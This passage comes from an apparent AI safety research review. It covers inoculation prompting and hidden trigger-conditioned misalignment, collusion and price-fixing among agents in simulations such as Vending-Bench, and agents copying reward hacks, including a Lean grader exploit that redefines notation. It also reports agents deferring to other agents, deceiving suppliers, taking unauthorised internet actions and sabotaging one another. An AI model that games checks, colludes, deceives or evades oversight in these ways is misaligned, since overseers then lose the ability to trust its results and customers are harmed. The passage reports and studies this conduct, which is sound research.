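Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that some cheating will earn reward and try to change what the model learns from it. They permit or request the cheat in the training prompt, so that it counts as following instructions, and remove that prompt before release. In one version, which *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces, they ask the model to exploit every opportunity and tell it, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

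*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an early test in which researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on programming examples that all cheated. When the training data included an inoculation prompt, which tells the model to cheat, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same examples without it. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of cases during training, but did so almost never once the researchers removed the sentence hinting at it.

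The prompt has to be present when the cheating happens. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether training a model on documents meant to change its beliefs about reward hacking would have the same effect, but the training did not prevent emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production training, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It is less effective against reward hacking itself. The same paper cites work by Wong and colleagues in which it gave only partial protection during reinforcement learning. Despite inoculation, Opus 4.6 still tried to cheat in most of its attempts at METR's MirrorCode test, though nobody can say how much worse the rate would have been without it, because there is no otherwise identical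 model to compare.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the misconduct may remain and reappear when a prompt contains a certain cue. In one experiment they trained GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking answers that together matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without an inoculation prompt gave Hitler as their name in 31% of replies. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of replies once the prompt was removed. Restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, produced a substantial rate. The behaviour apparently depended on the prompt's form as much as on its meaning.

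That experiment used text the model had not written, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning in an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt and asked unrelated questions, 11.6% of replies were misaligned if the model had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt. The same method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they do not show that Claude models have hidden triggers, only that good results on standard questions cannot rule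 them out.

Two simpler remedies have the same weakness to different degrees. Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as Python code. When the model was instead trained on 10,000 good conversations after the bad data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned under the same prompt. That is about ten times the rate without the Python cue, but low enough that later training looks much more useful than dilution, at least for this kind of misconduct.

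*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training task with how strictly the developer will evaluate it. The model can then learn how its behaviour should differ between lax and strict evaluation, and the developer can use the strict label after release. The paper tests this in two deliberately small experiments, which provide little evidence about a frontier model that might notice when the label is false.

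### Optimising against the worst plausible aim

Another approach is to treat the proxy as uncertain. Developers already do this crudely when they penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues go further and consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy over the original behaviour. Their agent maximises its result under the least favourable of these rewards.

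In the earlier example, a robot starts by cleaning each of three rooms half the time, and the proxy counts only room A. The method rejects a robot that always cleans A but abandons B and C, because it could lose about 1.2. A robot that always cleans all three rooms would gain 1.5, but the method rejects it too because it has the same worst case. The proxy contains no information about B and C, so the method cannot distinguish neglecting them from cleaning them perfectly. It avoids harm by giving up improvements that the proxy does not measure.

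In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalises drift. They did not test their method on a frontier model, and the limits described earlier still apply, so such guarantees do not cover an agent that invents a new exploit.

### Better checking

A more reliable proxy would leave less to exploit. As *The Verification Horizon* argues, checks have to improve along with the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives an idea of how much checking long tasks such as reports and spreadsheets can take. Its system draws on ten attempts at each task, checks their individual claims against evidence over many steps, and delivers a finished product with a record of the checks. This is slow, but perhaps acceptable when quality matters more than speed.

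Using such a system in training is harder, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt and *VeriHarness* does not produce one. A report may contain forty correct claims and two false ones, and a single score must reflect how much the false ones matter. Any scoring formula is another proxy, which a model could exploit by adding easy, correct claims to outweigh the false ones. *VeriHarness* leaves scoring to future work. It also uses the same model to produce and check the work, so its results do not show whether a model can check the work of a more capable one.

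## When do competing agents collude, and what stops them?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to compete, because one agent's success did not hurt the others. Agents that set prices for rival sellers do have a reason, since each can usually gain by undercutting the rest. Collusion among them lasts only if something makes undercutting unattractive, and economists usually explain this by the fact that the rivals will compete again.

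### Why a rival might keep its price high

Suppose two agents set prices every day. If both keep their prices high, each earns 10 a round. An agent that undercuts the other earns 18 once, but then the other cuts its price too, and both earn 6 in every later round. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round's earnings compared with this round's. It is below 1 if the agent prefers earlier money or if the game might end. Colluding for good is worth

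10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and cheating on the partner is worth

18 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that colluding is at least as good when 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ, or

δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 6) = 2/3

With a weight of 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and cheating 72, but with a weight of 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and cheating 24, so collusion breaks down.

Two agents that start with high prices and answer any price cut with one of their own will satisfy this condition without making an agreement or exchanging a message. They don't need any ill will towards customers either. If ordinary competition pays 6, the "punishment" is just a return to competing. An agent that learns from experience doesn't even need the idea of collusion, only a record in which price cuts were followed by weeks of low profit.

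Under this condition, slower detection, fines and additional sellers all make collusion harder. If a cheat goes unnoticed for two rounds instead of one, the required weight rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. An expected fine of 1 for each round of collusion raises it from 0.67 to 0.75, and an expected fine of 4 makes collusion no better than competing. The required weight also rises with the number of sellers. If *n* identical sellers share the customers equally, a tiny price cut wins every customer, and competition leaves no profit, then the required weight is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

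But meeting the condition only makes lasting collusion possible. Competing in every round is also stable, because an agent gains nothing by raising its price alone. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two outcomes real agents reach.

### Experiments with pricing algorithms

The experimental evidence begins with Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), who studied pricing agents that used Q-learning. Such an agent keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in each situation and increasingly chooses the price with the best estimate. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and they answered a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) then found that agents built on language models also collude on price. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that innocuous phrases in the prompt changed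 how much they colluded. A seller could therefore end up with a colluding agent without mentioning rivals in the prompt.

Collusion between Q-learning agents breaks easily because each agent's strategy is fitted to the rival it trained with, and a new rival disrupts it. Language models seem to be more adaptable. According to Cahyono, *On the fragility of AI agent collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that collusion survived between language models of different sizes but not between a language model and a Q-learning agent. Adding sellers reduced collusion, as the theory predicts, though not steadily. In another study, language models acting as firms divided markets among themselves without being told to.

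### Cartels in a vending-machine simulation

Vending-Bench, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, and that they also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic partly explained this in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). It found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8 and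 reported that the new model did not show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench.

That account is too favourable about cartels. On the same day, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it accepted a deal, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened agents that cut their prices with a price war, which is the punishment in the repeated game. However, Andon Labs no longer saw the deception and power-seeking.

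The evidence about the cause is also limited. Anthropic's explanation mentions dishonesty but not price-fixing, and it compares two models that probably differed in other ways. Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days later. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the two models colluded at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so email volume explains only part of the difference. If the rise is real, either Fable 5 had similar business training or that training was not the only cause.

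Removing the training reduced how much money the model made. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Most of the loss seems to have come from poor business sense rather than less collusion, since Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the misconduct, and any developer with customers to satisfy has a reason to restore them.

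Later models broke cartels as readily as they formed them. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July arena game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke truces and invented supplier bids on its way to what was then a record score.

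A year of trading gives an agent plenty of future earnings to protect, so Sol's immediate betrayal looks short-sighted by the repeated-game condition. But the arena may not reward profit alone. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an earlier arena prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Under such a threat, an agent benefits from a cartel only if it gains more than its rivals do. In theory, the fixed end date also undermines collusion. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both agents cheat then, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Models that collude anyway are not carrying this reasoning all the way back.

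The pattern had changed again by September, when Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude but all deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for. It won three of the four arena games, so an agent can evidently do well without colluding.

These models often detect that they are in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the paper describing the test, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). This could bias the results either way, since some models excused collusion because it hurt no real customers, while others avoided it because they expected the simulation to punish it. The rates therefore poorly predict what the same models would do with a real shop, but the differences between models under the same rules still need explaining.

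### Offering agents a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether a model would accept a tool for colluding. They had four agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, make claims about them and challenge one another's bluffs. In Cleanup, they compete for apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to one partner or secret strategic hints for the pair. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. The agent could refuse, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

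Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the hints and the channel, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. Removing the instruction to maximise points made no difference to the eight models with downloadable weights. It cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, but its acceptance of the channel stayed at 100%.

The refusals depended on the wording. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the same private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused two tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms, so its refusals did not correspond closely to whether a tool was fair. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutrally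 worded offer.

Accepting an optional tool in a game about bluffing is weaker evidence of collusion than forming a cartel, because an agent might reasonably take the offer as permission. The finding about wording matters more, because someone who wanted agents to collude would not describe the tool as unfair.

*Colosseum* tested what two members of a cooperative team do when given a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models through tasks such as sharing hospital resources and allocating software work. With ordinary instructions, the pair gained some advantage over its teammates with 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance. When told to maximise its own joint reward, the pair gained an advantage with 15.

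The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Messages sent under ordinary instructions looked clearly more collusive than before in only 2 of the 19 models, so a monitor reading them would have missed most of any advantage there was. The opposite case, "collusion on paper", may arise because a pair lacks the power to carry out its plan. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

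### How collusion outlasts the incentive

Cahyono's experiments start with agents that already collude. Two agents each check a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. A rule lets them accept only on the basis of the other agent's complete log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and messages can hold only 200, so an agent must always reject to obey the rule. But a verdict earns 10 points when it matches whether the work was done correctly, so accepting usually scores higher than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

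Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had colluded twice, saved the history, and restarted from it many times with one thing changed. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
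| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

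The repeated-game condition cannot explain the third row, because once the reward had stopped, accepting earned no more than rejecting and neither agent could punish the other. Cahyono concludes that each agent kept accepting because of its own record of the interaction, including its past acceptances and its stated reasons for them. Each pair had accepted together only twice before the reward stopped. In a smaller trial with GPT-6-Luna, collusion lasted only while the agents could still see rewarded episodes.

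It is debatable whether this counts as collusion, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and Cahyono concedes that accepting a summary was at first a reasonable adaptation. The results also do not show that price cartels would be equally persistent. Cahyono tried two market games, but new agents did not reliably compete in them, so former colluders had no honest behaviour to return to.

The design separates the effect of the incentive from that of the model. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, whichever model they used, so the incentive was necessary for collusion in this game. How quickly collusion formed depended on the model. With the reward on and no memory of earlier play, all 15 DeepSeek pairs had colluded twice within five episodes, compared with four of 15 Gemini pairs and two of 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs.

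In five arena games, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same customers and could all email each other. Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing deal, Opus 4.8 accepted some, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Here too, the market made collusion possible and potentially profitable, but it did not determine which models would attempt it.

### Prohibitions, penalties and rewards for informing

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't always work. In Cahyono's game, the rule against accepting summaries was in force throughout, and the notice that rewards had ended reminded agents that it still applied, but they broke it anyway. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a prohibition in the prompt with an enforced rule in simulated markets where firms choose how much to produce. According to Cahyono's summary, the prohibition was unreliable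 and the enforced rule worked.

A bare prohibition doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that was colluding for profit still has the same reason to. It also leaves the agent to decide what counts as a breach. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Agents also learn from experience to ignore a rule that nobody enforces. One Gemini agent in Cahyono's experiment recalled that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", and accepted.

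Some models choose not to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to in Vending-Bench, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined, Andon Labs found that it seemed to fear the consequences instead. Such restraint will last only as long as the agent expects somebody to impose consequences. The arena's management never acted on complaints, though it answered each one with a message that it might or might not act.

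Penalties had mixed results in Cahyono's game, but they were mild. Accepting correct work earned 10 points and the penalty took 10 away, so an agent that broke the rule usually ended up no worse off than one that obeyed it. The audit message, which named the violation, cut collusion sharply in GPT-6-Luna and much less in the other two models. A penalty that clearly outweighed the reward might have reduced collusion more.

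*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that gives cooperating robots and other machines an incentive to report collusion within their group. Each agent pays a deposit on joining. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and the agents it exposes pay a penalty. To discourage false accusations, the informer must also put down a deposit, which it loses if the report is invalid. Encryption protects the informer's identity. In simulations and tests with real machines, the scheme brought performance close to the level without collusion.

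In the pricing example, an agent that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 gets 100 from colluding and 72 from cheating, so a reward for informing would have to exceed 28, ignoring fines. Colluders can respond by making each member post a bond that it forfeits if it informs. With a bond of 30, the reward would have to exceed 58. *Breaking the Secret* anticipates this tactic, as well as agents that first collect the profits of collusion and then the reward for reporting it. Its theoretical argument assumes that agents are rational and pursue their own payoff. Cahyono's agents went on colluding when there was nothing left to gain, which is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

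Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the agents' private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did checking the colluders' claims against independent information. But agents might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which a monitor that looks only for open agreements would miss.

### Replacing, resetting and mixing agents

In Cahyono's game, once the reward had stopped, replacing one colluder ended joint acceptance because the new agent obeyed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept unverified work too, and in two of the three models collusion returned faster than it formed between two new agents.

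Once the reward had stopped, wiping both memories ended collusion in every history, but a partial wipe usually did not. Deleting the agents' past messages ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% in Gemini and left DeepSeek at 100%. A full wipe also erases what the agents remember of their legitimate work. If the reward stays in place, the wipe may only delay the return of collusion, as the last row of the table shows for DeepSeek.

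A more reliable remedy was to remove the reason for breaking the rule. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, told the agents that complete logs now fitted, and planted faulty work. Former colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, even though their memories were intact and no monitor was watching. The remedy was easy to find because Cahyono had built the message limit into the game. In a market, the corresponding cause is that high prices are profitable, and allowing longer messages would not change that.

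Mixing models from different developers did not reliably prevent collusion in Cahyono's game. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs after a different model replaced one of the colluders. Which models were used mattered more than whether they were mixed, and DeepSeek replacements started colluding fastest.

A partner that reliably refuses is more useful for preventing collusion. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the secret hints every time, but they nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share the hints. Claude declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an active alliance. In a market with more sellers, one refusal does not stop the others from making a deal, although the seller that stays out can undercut them. GPT-5.5, which accepted no cartel proposals in the five arena games, finished ahead of Fable 5, which had made all the proposals.

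## Why do agents on the same side join in one another's cheating?

An agent that joins a price cartel expects higher profits, but an agent on a team may join in a teammate's cheating even though it often gains nothing and usually has instructions not to cheat. There are four main explanations. The agent may do what other agents tell it because its training rewarded that (deference). It may copy what it sees them do (imitation). It may notice a problem and leave it to somebody else (diffusion of responsibility). Or the agents may act alike without influencing one another, because they are copies of one model in the same situation (correlated behaviour). Real incidents usually involve more than one of these, but experiments can partly separate them because deference needs an instruction, imitation needs an example, and correlated behaviour needs no contact.

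### A shared library of false proofs

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They could talk on a bulletin board or by direct message, and whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into a library that every agent could read. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would be detected, but only the grader enforced the ban.

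According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems in about an hour when one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader, which blocked four Lean commands but not the one that changes notation. An agent could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that, for example, a hard statement about prime numbers meant that a number equals itself. The text of the conjecture stayed the same, and the grader passed the "proof".

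Agents that searched the library for good techniques found these false proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their notes. Within 27 minutes they had "solved" the other 34 problems. Of the 100 agents, 9% used the exploit without hesitation, 5% refused at first and then used it, 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that quotes the DeepMind paper, gives the same figures for the first three groups. The combined 14% that used the exploit understates the temptation, because more than a third of the agents that knew about the cheating took part.

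One objector checked the library and told three others that "there is no math". Another confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the bug and quit. Some organised a boycott or asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. But no objector could remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over.

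The rules also penalised objectors, because each problem closed permanently once any agent submitted an accepted answer. One agent that changed its mind wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Another saw cheats go unpunished and concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff. These agents had a competitive motive as well as an example to follow, so the case cannot show how much imitation alone contributed.

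A quarter of these agents objected, whereas no agent is known to have warned a human during the attack on Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) suggests this is because OpenAI's agents mostly found their message board while already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents likely to object never saw it. DeepMind's library was open to all agents, which spread the exploit but also let honest agents discover the fraud.

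### Copying a cheat that worked

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested imitation more directly, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. The agents were told not to write code to fit the tests, and they were allowed to stop and report the fault.

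When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat shows an agent how to pass and also suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid planted the same kind of cheat in the record and varied what came with it. The last three rows of the table come from a separate experiment.

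| What agents saw along with the cheat | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An "accepted" label and a sentence explaining acceptance | 81 of 84 |
| The sentence only | 74 of 84 |
| The label only | 68 of 84 |
| Neither | 54 of 84 |
| Neither, but the cheater recommends the cheat in a team chat | 53 of 84 |
| Neither, but an honest teammate warns against it in the chat | 18 of 84 |

Apparent permission matters, but a working example was enough for most agents to cheat. Rejecting a cheat therefore gave limited protection, partly because the rejected code still showed other agents how to do it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

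Agents repeated an accepted cheat almost as often when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it appeared to be a teammate's (84 of 84), so "peer pressure" would be a misleading name for most of this effect. Who had actually written the cheat mattered much more. In the same experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written.

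Models differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may not behave this way. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

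Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. The experiment assigned a cheating neighbour only to the agents next to the planted cheater, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so one persistent cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

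Warnings worked best when the cheat had not yet been marked as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. The objectors at DeepMind were in the worse position, because the library had accepted the false proofs before anyone complained. A notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

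Switching to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39%, so most of the effect did not carry over.

### Taking orders from other agents

Some agents on OpenAI's message board went beyond copying and carried out assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator, which had no authority over them.

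OpenAI thinks its training contributed to this. Its models learn to launch subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. A subagent that acts on its orchestrator's messages will usually help the group succeed, so this training plausibly rewards treating another agent's message as an instruction. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part in making agents defer to one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes rare cases in which agents cooperated during training even with the tool switched off. One agent would leave a note in shared storage, often just as a reminder to itself. Another would find it, infer that other agents were present and start trading information there, and training then reinforced the habit.

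Deference has the weakest support of the four explanations. It rests on OpenAI's reading of its own records, and nobody has published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without subagent training. It also explains little of Vaid's results, where the cheater's recommendation made no difference.

A second incident shows that other developers' models also cooperate without permission, as OpenAI's did. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in July in which agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all of them. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with others on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and in some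 runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. If such training explains both incidents, developers could change it. Anderson would be more worried if agents had learned from hard tasks in general that finding allies helps, because they could learn that from almost any demanding training.

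Agents sometimes fight one another instead of deferring. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents sharing one codebase had orders to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. This makes the remedy harder to design, because training agents to resist one another may cause more of this conflict. The vending-machine tests showed that Anthropic's attempt to harden Claude against hostile agents had already contributed to dishonesty.

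### Leaving the problem to somebody else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent running the same model. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

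Either one agent built the whole program, or a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not consistently do worse in teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

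Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for the three behaviours. This suggests diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap. However, the labelling model had information about how each run had ended, which may have affected its labels. Also, in the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

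Tests that changed who was responsible give firmer evidence. When the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with power to edit any file, the team's average sepsis score rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks. Telling every coder it was personally responsible did not close the gap, and neither did reviews by other agents, even when they focused on safety. A group chat helped only some models. In consulting-proposal tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar benefit with Opus 4.1.

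These were all Claude models, and neglecting a safety goal is not the same as cheating. Diffusion of responsibility better explains why some agents see cheating and do nothing than why others join in. During the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, some agents considered warning a human but decided it was not their job.

Teams can also fail when each agent serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such teams with a single agent that served everyone. The teams did worse in all four settings tested: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%.

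Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Adding a team leader improved the results at every size. In the clinic, agents often knew that a patient was urgent but offered a later appointment or other advice. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. These agents were not cheating, so a bad group result is not in itself evidence that misconduct has spread.

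### The same model many times over

Agents can also cheat in the same way without seeing one another's work. In Vaid's first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and no such sentence. Many copies of one model had independently taken the same sentence as permission. Such correlated behaviour can produce the first cheats, which other agents then imitate.

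*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect further in experiments on sharing scarce resources. Groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight of their requests. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts, and in others each saw a different one. The researchers used the same set of prompts in both conditions and changed only how they grouped the agents. In two models, individual agents chose each service about equally often either way, but the groups did much better when their members saw different numbers.

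People's differences can keep them from all making the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning pushed similar agents in the same direction, while people's responses varied. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes, and no agent did. The paper attributes this to similar agents receiving the same information, though its design did not test whether variety helped the people. In the attack on Hugging Face, nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so nobody can tell how many joined because of what others were doing and how many would have attacked anyway.

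### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but a safe agent may not stay safe in a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and shut it down.

The argument starts with one agent that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a sensible human will allow the good action and block the bad one. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to wait.

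Now suppose two countries each have an agent that responds to cyber threats. The table shows what one agent gets, depending on what the other does.

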